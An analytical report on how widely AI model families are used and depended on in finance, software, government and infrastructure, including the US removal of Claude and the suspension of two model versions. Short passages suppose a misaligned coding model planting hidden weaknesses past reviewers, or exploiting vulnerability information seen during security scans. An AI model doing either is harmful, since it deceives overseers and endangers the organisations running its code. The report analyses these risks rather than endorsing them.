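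Buyers' records are incomplete too. The US Treasury's inventory didn't list Claude, although a spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. FedScoop found Claude or Anthropic in the inventories of about half of the 20 agencies it reviewed, and said that was almost certainly an undercount. Omissions like these make the count too low. Routing and outdated entries can make it too high or too low, because a product may still be listed under a family it no longer uses.

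### What EU rules already require

Two sets of EU rules require some of the missing data. The first, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and submit it to supervisors, as the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* explains.

The registers are designed to capture chains of suppliers. Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* describes how a firm ranks each supplier, from 1 for the closest to higher numbers for subcontractors further away. bunq's assistant uses Claude through Bedrock, so AWS would have rank 1 and Anthropic could have rank 2. If every bank ranked the suppliers of every AI product, supervisors could count the banks that rely on Anthropic, including those that don't deal with it directly.

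The rules require a firm to list all of its direct suppliers, but subcontractors only when they underpin services that support critical or important functions. The EU's supervisors limited the requirement to keep it proportionate, according to a copy of their report posted on RegAlert. A bank that doesn't consider its help desk important could therefore leave Anthropic out. Another common mistake is to record only the reseller or only the cloud provider instead of the whole chain, according to Copla's *14 regulator comments on DORA RoI* (2026), guidance from a company that sells register software. This would hide the firm's link to Anthropic.

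The registers are in use, but data collection was uneven in their second year. In 2026 the European Banking Authority added a data quality check that could require firms to resubmit in April. Belgium's regulator, the FSMA, asked only a limited number of companies for data and let them confirm that nothing had changed, according to its *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*. This limited collection is a weakness for tracking AI models, since the leading supplier can change within a year.

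Supervisors have already used the registers to find concentration. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports that in November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical to EU finance. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as including providers of clouds, data centres, networks and specialist financial technology, but does not mention AI model developers as a category. A developer whose models reach banks mainly through cloud providers would be hard to spot, because the registers often stop at the cloud provider. Even a perfect register would list companies and services, not model versions, and would cover only finance.

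The second set of rules concerns developers. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One criterion is the model's reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once the model has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users.

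These criteria guide the Commission's decision and do not require companies to publish user numbers. The Commission may rarely need the criteria for the largest families, because Article 51 of the Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of users matters more for a widely used model below that threshold, though the Commission also weighs the model's size, autonomy and access to tools.

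The word "registered" also leaves out most embedded use. A vendor that builds Claude into a product for 2,000 European companies may count as only one registered user. But if "made available" includes every business that could select a model in its cloud account, a new model might pass 10,000 on its first day without anyone using it. The criterion also applies to each model separately, so a family's users could be spread over several versions, with many firms counted under more than one.

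The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the main effects as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, more room to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger role for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. It does not list any change to the user-number criteria. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive oversight of products built on general-purpose models, but only when the same company or group makes both the product and the model. This covers OpenAI's ChatGPT but not a product like Andesite's, which contains another company's model.

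Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It could ask Anthropic how many businesses use Claude. For sales through Amazon, though, Anthropic may know little beyond the total, and Amazon may know only which vendor's account sent the requests. To identify a customer equivalent to the VA, the Commission would also need the vendors' customer lists.

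## Concentration in finance, software, government and infrastructure

The evidence on which model families are used varies widely by sector. Financial firms have told researchers whose models they use, and OpenAI was well ahead around the start of 2026. In software development, Anthropic ranks first according to the best estimate. The evidence for the US government is a count of agencies that list Claude, which doesn't cover rival families. Companies that run power grids, water systems, phone networks and railways publish almost nothing about which model families they use.

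### Finance: which models firms use

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has the broadest figures. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre's researchers asked financial firms and regulators around the world which developers' foundation models they used. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, that users can adapt to many tasks. Respondents could name several developers.

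| Developer | All financial firms (342) | Fintechs (198) | Traditional institutions (144) | Regulators and central banks (130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% | 48% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% | 12% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| No foundation model | 5% | 2% | 9% | 24% |

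OpenAI led in every group. Fintechs, which are firms built around financial technology, used each of the three leading families more than banks, insurers and other traditional institutions did.

Each firm counts once, whatever its size, and most were not large. More than a third had 50 employees or fewer, and 5% had more than 50,000. Participation was voluntary, and 58% of the firms were based in emerging or developing economies. Anthropic's share was higher in advanced economies (39% of firms) than elsewhere (31%), but lower among traditional institutions than among fintechs, so its share in a sample of big Western banks could be higher or lower.

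The survey's Microsoft option referred to Phi, Microsoft's own group of small models, but some respondents probably chose it because they use Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which run partly on OpenAI's models. If so, the survey understates how many institutions use OpenAI's models.

Because firms named 2.6 developers each on average, these percentages can't be used in the concentration index. An alternative is to measure the leading developers' share of all mentions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received about 54% of mentions from the 615 respondents who answered the question, a group that includes companies that sell AI to financial firms. A contribution to the report from the Bank for International Settlements puts the top five developers' share above 80%, but the published counts put it at about 68%.

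The Bank of England has used a similar measure in its two-yearly survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported, 73% of cloud providers and 33% of data providers, so models were much less concentrated than cloud services. But these shares are based on counts of mentions, which, like customer counts, don't measure how much firms used each supplier.

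The 2026 edition of the UK survey shows that financial firms increasingly get their most important AI from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) states that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most to a firm, rose from 35% to 53%. The total number of these systems also rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half.

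These percentages don't measure reliance on any model family. The survey covers older kinds of machine learning as well as language models, and in 2024 foundation models made up only 17% of the uses that firms reported. A system that a bank builds itself may still run on another company's model. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms had internal workflows built on external foundation models. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of the UK total.

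Cloud services remain highly concentrated. The three largest suppliers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Model concentration and cloud concentration create different risks. A bank that rents both Claude and Llama from Amazon could switch models if Claude failed, but might lose both if Amazon did. A bank that rents Claude from both Amazon and Google could switch clouds if Amazon failed, but would have no other model to turn to if Claude did.

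### Finance: what the models do

Most of the work is internal or involves customer support. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of firms were at least piloting AI to automate processes, 75% to write software and 74% to support customers. Fewer used it to detect fraud (57%) or model credit risk (54%). These figures cover all types of AI, and banks used older kinds of machine learning for fraud and credit long before language models existed.

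Few firms give the models much freedom. 凤凰网 reports that 80% of the UK firms surveyed had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to make trading decisions by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms. That figure may also leave out firms whose agents have some authority but not a high degree of autonomy, such as an agent that can refund a small card charge without asking anyone. The action footprint of any one family in UK finance is probably small, though larger than the 2% figure suggests.

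A model can also affect markets without any authority, because people act on its answers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The paper linked ChatGPT outages to trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using one developer's product for its absence to show up in market data.

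There is moderately good evidence on which model families financial firms use, but poor evidence on how much they use each one, and the firms themselves may not know. In the 2026 UK survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems they got from outside, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

### Finance: warnings and critical suppliers

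International bodies have often warned about reliance on a few model suppliers, but few measurements support these warnings. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote in October 2025 that the market for pre-trained models tends towards concentration because developing a large model requires so much money, computing power and data. It added that financial institutions seemed to be making only limited use of generative AI in critical functions. Closed models can tie a firm to the supplier's infrastructure, while a firm can store and run an open-weight model itself. The FSB also warned that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them all.

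The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has issued two warnings about AI and financial stability. *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), published in May, is mainly about attackers. Banks share software, clouds and payment networks, so an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in one widely used program could hit many banks at once, whether or not the banks use the same model or any model. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), published in July, is more relevant to the footprint of a single model family. It identifies shared dependence on a small number of cloud, data or model providers as the main systemic risk in financial infrastructure and operations.

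The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned in July 2026 that the concentration of AI development outside the EU amplifies those risks (ESRB, 2026).

Measurement lags behind partly because few authorities collect the data. The Cambridge researchers found that only a fraction of regulators gather information on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and that nearly half had no plans to start within two years. An FSB survey of its members received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents that collect data on AI do so through surveys, which are usually voluntary and often one-off. Their definitions of AI also differ, which makes the results hard to combine.

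The FSB also lists misaligned AI systems as a threat to financial stability. It defines these as systems whose objectives or outputs diverge from what their developers or users intended, which includes confident factual errors. Even with this broad definition, the FSB found it hard to identify indicators that authorities could track. It suggested looking at firms' model inventories and how they manage risk. Inventories could show that 30 banks use the same model family, but not whether that family is misaligned.

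Neither the UK nor the EU has designated OpenAI or Anthropic as a critical supplier to finance. Morgan Lewis's list of the categories covered by the EU's November 2025 designations does not include AI model developers. The UK has a separate regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. The first four designations, which took effect in July 2026, were cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

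Google and Microsoft, which both develop models, are represented on the UK list, but the Treasury designated their cloud or operating companies, and oversight applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system. Whether it would cover a bank's use of Gemini depends on which Google services the regulators intend to oversee. The same question arises for a bank that rents Claude from Amazon, though Claude's developer is a separate company that the UK has not designated.

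The FCA's Sheldon Mills said the UK should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes a group of public and private organisations working on concentration risks, including those from model providers. In the 2026 UK survey, 40% of firms rated critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

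### Software

Anthropic appears to lead in coding. In the Menlo Ventures survey of November 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the enterprise market for coding models and OpenAI had 21%. The concentration index would be between 0.34 and 0.40, depending on how Google and everyone else divide the remaining 25%, compared with 0.28 for all enterprise API spending in the same survey.

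Menlo invests in Anthropic, but Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, also found Anthropic ahead in software development. Agreement between investors with opposing interests makes the ranking fairly credible. The size of the lead comes only from Menlo's estimate, which is now a year old. The shares may have changed a lot since then, because developers can switch tools more easily than a bank can rebuild its help desk.

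In software, the work ranges from suggesting the next few lines of a program to completing whole tasks. A coding agent reads a company's code, edits several files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes. It may have broad permissions on a developer's computer even if a person has to approve the code before it goes into a product.

Coding brings a model family into every other sector, most directly through organisations' own programmers. In the Cambridge survey, software engineering was the most mature use of AI in finance; 42% of firms had fully deployed it and another 33% were developing it. In the UK survey, operations and IT accounted for about 31% of AI systems, up from 22% in 2024, and no other area accounted for more than 11%. A spokesman told FedScoop that coding was the most common use of Anthropic's products at the US Treasury.

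A model family can also reach organizations indirectly, through their suppliers. Suppose a software company uses Claude to write part of a billing program and sells the program to a bank, a tax agency and a water company. All three then run code that Claude wrote, though none has a contract with Anthropic. None would list Claude in an inventory of its AI either, because the billing program itself may contain no AI.

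This route can reach almost everyone, even for a family with a modest share. Imagine a utility that buys software from 20 suppliers, each of which independently has a 10% chance of writing code with family A. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If the chance for each supplier is 21%, the same as OpenAI's share in Menlo's estimate, the result is 99%. At Anthropic's 54%, it is almost 100%. Market share is only a rough stand-in for the chance that a supplier uses a family. Still, by this measure every leading family reaches nearly every large organisation, so the measure is useless for comparing them. A useful comparison would have to consider how much code each family wrote and what that code controls.

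Reach through code is also weaker than reach through a running model. Finished code only follows its instructions, and the model that wrote it can't redirect it later. The billing program would also keep working if Anthropic withdrew Claude, although the supplier might take longer to fix it. The danger comes from what the code already contains. A family that tends to make the same security mistake could leave it in thousands of products. A misaligned model could in principle plant a hidden weakness to exploit later, but it would need to get it past reviewers and then find a way to use it.

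Reviewers might not catch such a weakness. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective, but it does not measure how many flaws get through. The IMF points out that AI can also remove vulnerabilities while software is in development. A company could have one model family review code that another wrote, which would help if the two tend to miss different flaws.

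The evidence for software is therefore moderately good on which model family leads, weak on the size of the lead, and almost nonexistent on which family generated the code that other sectors run.

### Government

In the best available count for government, FedScoop found that roughly half of 20 US agencies' AI inventories for 2025 mentioned Claude or another Anthropic tool. The true figure is almost certainly higher. The inventories exclude the Department of Defense, national security uses, and most research and development. Some agencies don't name the model or its maker. Agencies can also get Claude through Amazon, Google or Palantir, and some may list only that company.

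The count may also overstate how much work Claude was doing. An agency that planned to try Claude counts the same as one that had it in daily use, and several of the entries were at an early stage:

| Agency | Use of Claude or Anthropic tools | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, Goddard Space Flight Center | Editing documents and explaining code | Pilot |
| NASA, Langley Research Center | Helping staff with sensitive unclassified information | Planned |
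| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support | Testing |
| International Trade Administration | Reports, charts and research documents | In development or early use |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Coding and other tasks | Pilot |
| Customs and Border Protection | Summarising documents and generating content | Not stated |

The details of the last two come from FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. None of the six descriptions suggests that Claude could take an important action without a person's approval. "Decision support" comes closest, because an official who usually follows a model's advice gives the model influence even if it has no formal authority.

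The largest gap in FedScoop's count is that it covers only Anthropic. The count doesn't show how many of the inventories list OpenAI's or Google's models, so it measures how widely Claude had spread but not its share. It also describes 2025, before agencies began removing Claude on the president's orders.

Cheap government-wide offers make spending a poor guide to use as well. Anthropic and other companies offered their AI to federal agencies for about $1 per agency per year through a programme called OneGov. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted and gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025. In spending data, the department would therefore count for less than one person with a $20 monthly subscription. A contract for all staff also doesn't show how many of them used Claude. FedScoop could not establish how many agencies accepted the offer.

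The *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that Humphrey, the British central government's set of AI tools for civil servants, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tools summarise documents, take minutes and sort public responses to consultations, which is similar to the office work in the US inventories. The newspaper did not report how the work was divided among the three developers' models.

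The Cambridge survey is the only source here that compares model families across public bodies in many countries. Of the 130 financial regulators and central banks that took part, 48% used OpenAI's models, 22% Google's and 12% Anthropic's, while 24% used no foundation model. Financial regulators are a small and unusual part of government, though, so these shares are a poor guide to tax offices or hospitals. The evidence for government as a whole shows fairly well that a family is present somewhere, but it is weak on the family's share or authority.

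### Infrastructure

No public figures show how AI use in energy, water, telecoms and transport divides between model families. The few named examples concern office work or coding. Infrastructure companies use software for three kinds of work. Office staff write reports and answer customers. Programmers maintain systems for billing, scheduling and monitoring. Operators run the physical system, for example by opening valves, balancing a power grid or setting railway signals. A model with authority over the operators' work could cause immediate physical harm.

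In telecoms, the US company AT&T introduced an internal assistant called Ask AT&T in 2023, which used OpenAI's ChatGPT technology through Microsoft's cloud. Its first announced uses included helping programmers and translating documents. The example shows that staff used one model family for office and coding work, but not that any model controlled the network. AT&T may have added or changed models since then.

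The closest named example from the energy sector in the US inventories is the Idaho National Laboratory, which was piloting Claude for coding. The laboratory researches nuclear power and other energy technologies but does not supply electricity to the public. FedScoop also lists the Department of the Interior among the agencies whose inventories mention Anthropic. Part of that department runs large dams and hydroelectric plants, but nothing in FedScoop's account connects Claude with them. A researcher who counted these entries as "energy" or "water" would be mistaking the use of office software for control of infrastructure.

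There are no data to report on which model families water and transport operators use, even for office work. Their staff very likely use the same popular assistants as everyone else, but that is an inference from economy-wide surveys.

Financial infrastructure is slightly better documented. The IMF describes exchanges, clearing houses and payment systems using AI for monitoring and to detect unusual activity. It does not link these uses to particular model families, and specialised machine learning unrelated to GPT or Claude could be doing much of the work. Similarly, a power grid operator that says it uses AI may mean a small program that forecasts demand.

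Infrastructure companies also use frontier models for security work, and infrastructure providers were among the small group that first received Claude Mythos 5. When a company uses Mythos to search its software for weaknesses, the model may see detailed information about how the company's systems work and where they are weak. That information would be valuable to a misaligned system even if it had no authority to change anything.

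The strongest link between infrastructure and the other sectors is probably the software they share. In May 2026 the IMF said that finance shares some digital foundations with energy and telecoms, and that reliance on a few software platforms or cloud providers increases the impact of a failure, according to The Tribune's *IMF warns AI-driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets*. A utility that bans language models from its control room may still run an operating system, database or scheduling program that a coding model helped to write.

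The evidence on infrastructure is very weak. Operators have reasons to keep details of their control systems private, so a lack of public examples is only weak evidence that models are absent. An estimate of a model family's footprint should therefore treat the family's share of operational use in infrastructure as unknown rather than zero.

### The four sectors compared

The shares below have different denominators, so OpenAI's 76% in finance does not indicate a larger footprint than Anthropic's 54% in software.

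| Sector | Best available share | Source | Typical work | Quality of evidence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | OpenAI 76%, Google 57% and Anthropic 35% of firms, around the start of 2026 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Automating processes, customer support and coding | Moderate | How much work each family does, and with what authority |
| Software | Anthropic 54% and OpenAI 21% of the enterprise coding market, late 2025 | Tully and colleagues | Writing, testing and changing code | Moderate for the ranking, weak for the size of the lead | Which family wrote the code that other sectors run |
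| Government | Claude or other Anthropic tools in roughly half of 20 US agencies' inventories, 2025 | FedScoop | Drafting, summarising and coding | Fairly good for presence, weak for share | Equivalent counts for rival families, and military use |
| Infrastructure | None | – | Office work and coding, in the few named examples | Very weak | Any figure for operational use |

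## What happened when models were withdrawn or failed

Surveys and inventories can show where a model family is used, but not what would stop without it. The direct way to measure dependence is to remove a model and record what stops, for how long, and what people use instead. Replacement time is how long it takes before another model, or people, can do the same job acceptably. Several events in 2026 were rough tests of this. The US government removed Claude from its agencies, Anthropic suspended two versions for every customer, and outages repeatedly interrupted the main AI services.

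### Civilian agencies

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Agencies had six months to comply, and their statements to FedScoop soon after the order varied widely.

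| Agency | First response | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | About 100 engineers stopped coding with Claude | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok in testing |
| State Department | Planned to take Claude out of StateChat, which thousands of staff use | Other models already in StateChat |
| Health and Human Services | Switched off staff access, then began planning for other systems that rely on Claude | None named |
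| Office of Personnel Management | Stopped a trial | None named; the agency expected no effect on its work |
| International Trade Administration | Stopped using Claude | None named |
| NASA | Began reviewing its AI tools and promised to meet the deadline | None named for its two chatbots |

The Treasury is the clearest case of a quick replacement. Its spokesman said the engineers had moved easily to other tools. The claim is plausible, though he had a reason to make it because the Treasury secretary had just announced the change publicly. Coding agents from different developers do much the same job, and engineers can run the same tests on the new tool's code.

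StateChat could continue running because its users lost only one of several models. A source told FedScoop that the order showed the department was right to build the chatbot on more than one model.

The Office of Personnel Management also stopped quickly, but this is weak evidence about dependence because its staff had barely begun to use the tool. A function that ends without a replacement may be unimportant, or its users may be putting up with the loss. FedScoop's account doesn't show which was true at the International Trade Administration.

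The Department of Health and Human Services cut off its staff's direct access to Claude at once. In a later email, it asked its divisions' technology chiefs to identify which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, without changing anything yet. Apparently the department could find the Claude it had bought directly much faster than the Claude inside other products. The Department of Veterans Affairs didn't answer FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear what happened to the Andesite security tool that ran on Claude.

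### Why the Pentagon took longer

Claude was much harder to remove from the military's classified networks. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model".

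A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. The rest of the transition was slower because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, its replacement had to pass security reviews, and users had to learn how the new model tended to fail. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

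Claude was probably hardest to replace in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (4 March 2026) reported that Maven used multiple prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows built with Claude. A prompt that works reliably with Claude may not work with GPT, so engineers have to retest each one and may have to rewrite it.

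On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Eleven days later Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

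On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180 days had run out on 2 September, so the department had missed its own deadline unless it had granted extensions. Michael didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of. If it was a percentage of systems, the share of work could have been higher or lower, and the last 10% may have been the hardest to move.

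### When Claude left Maven

Accounts of when Claude left Maven conflict. Michael said in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two weeks later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. It cited the BBC on the military's wider use of OpenAI's models, and Fortune and Reuters on the military's struggle to remove Claude from critical systems.

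The Fortune and Reuters reports both date from March, so they don't contradict Michael's claim that Maven moved later. But neither Michael nor Sankar is neutral about how well the move went, because Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven. They may also mean different things by "replaced". A new model can be running in Maven while engineers are still rebuilding workflows that used the old one.

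The statements still allow a rough estimate. If Stanley's remark covered Maven, the move began no earlier than mid-April, seven weeks after the president's order. If "months ago" means at least two months before 10 September, the move ended by about 10 July, four and a half months after the order. Replacing Claude in Maven therefore probably took between two and five months, and replacing it in all classified systems took more than six. Nearly all of Claude's classified work would count towards its dependence footprint if the limit were one month, but about a tenth would if it were six and a half months.

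The government's actions are better evidence of its dependence on Claude than its officials' statements. It declared Claude a national security risk and barred other contractors from using it, yet required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

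Claude had little authority despite this dependence, and people decided what to do with its summaries. Kahn described Claude on the classified networks as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to weapons.

The planners also depended more on having a model than on having Claude in particular. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. The figure comes from the company that sells the system, and other software in Maven presumably does part of the work. But even if the real saving is a tenth as large, the military couldn't return to manual planning at the same pace.

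It turned instead to models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and to open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar said that people who build applications on the platform choose among them. Claude's share of classified language-model work fell from nearly all to perhaps a tenth in about six months, while the military's total use of AI probably didn't fall.

It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The comparison may be unfair, since they were probably remembering a version of Claude from before the ban. Another official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That isn't a fair comparison of the models either, because the official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which didn't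 let staff build agents or connect a model to their email.

Kahn warned that people who have learned where Claude makes mistakes may keep checking for those while the new model makes different ones. A count of completed moves would not capture this problem. She expected a slightly higher risk of people trusting the new model too much in the first months.

### The court case and influence over new versions

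Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had designated it under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

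On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

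A central question was how much control a developer keeps over a model that a customer is already running. Anthropic argued in April that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them, and that Anthropic could not see, control or shut them down afterward, according to Axios's *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Michael worried that the company could alter a model's weights and safeguards. He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

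The majority replied that Anthropic could influence Claude without a remote switch, because it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The majority added that the department can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

Anthropic had a point about individual versions of the model, and the majority had a point about the model family as a whole. A copy on a classified network is a fixed file, so the developer can't change it from outside. A customer that never updates is safe from later changes but falls behind, and most customers of the leading models update within months. Testing each version before installing it helps only if the tests would reveal the problem.

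The same reasoning applies to the models that replaced Claude, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also train each new version of their models. According to the majority, a supplier can count as a risk even if it has no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

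The judges decided only that the department had enough support for its conclusion and had acted within the law, so the ruling isn't evidence that Anthropic would have disabled Claude. But a misaligned trait could also spread through a model family by the route the judges described. If a flaw in training carried over from one version to the next, each routine update would deliver it to customers, whether or not the developer knew about it.

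The majority also accepted the department's argument that excluding only the risky uses would have been slow and expensive, because officials would have had to examine every possible use of Claude by each of the main contractors. The department therefore banned the whole model family without first measuring its footprint.

### Two versions suspended in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified a recall, but disabled both models the same day. They were unavailable for almost three weeks.

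CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying. It probably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, especially those who use Claude through another company's product. A bank's customers, for example, don't give Anthropic proof of nationality when they use the bank's assistant.

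The suspension is weak evidence of how much customers depend on the Claude family. The two models had come out only three days earlier, according to Asia Times, so hardly anyone had rebuilt important work around them. Every other Claude model kept working, including Opus 4.8, which already answered the requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. Most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, under the same contract and with largely the same prompts.

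Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably includes everyone who had access. A model version can evidently reach a huge number of people within days even if almost none of them depend on it.

The loss may have been more serious for the small group with Mythos 5, though even they could not have relied on it for long. They had it for security work that Fable 5 would have passed to the older model.

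The event is more useful as evidence of how much notice customers get. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to replace Claude. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 in the afternoon and acted on it that day, so its customers had hours at most. An organisation that needs two weeks to switch could have met the Pentagon's deadline but could not have switched in time in June. If a similar order covered every Claude model, customers would have no older version to return to. The dependence footprint one day after withdrawal would then matter more than the footprint after six months.

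### Counting outages

Outages are shorter than withdrawals but much more frequent. Ookla, an internet measurement company, studied them using 3.72 million US reports to Downdetector, its website for reporting problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results, which cover 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a severe disruption whenever a service's daily reports exceeded ten times that service's median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth, and to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

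| Service | Severe disruption days, January to March 2026 | Share of the quarter's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39 | 43% |
| Gemini | 7 | 8% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 | 3% |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 2% |

Reaching the threshold on almost half of all days does not show that Claude was down on those days. The threshold is ten times the median number of daily reports over the whole period, and Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when more people began using it. Those quiet months make up about 195 of the 471 days in the study. If all of them had fewer reports than the days that followed, Claude's median day was quieter than about 85% of the days after mid-July. Ten times that median is a low threshold for a service that was growing quickly. ChatGPT already had a large audience at the start, so it needed many more reports to reach its own threshold.

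The growth of the total is misleading for the same reason. Without Claude, the count rose from at most six in the first quarter of 2025 to 12 in the first quarter of 2026. Disruptions at the other three services therefore at least doubled, but didn't grow more than eightfold as the headline figures suggest.

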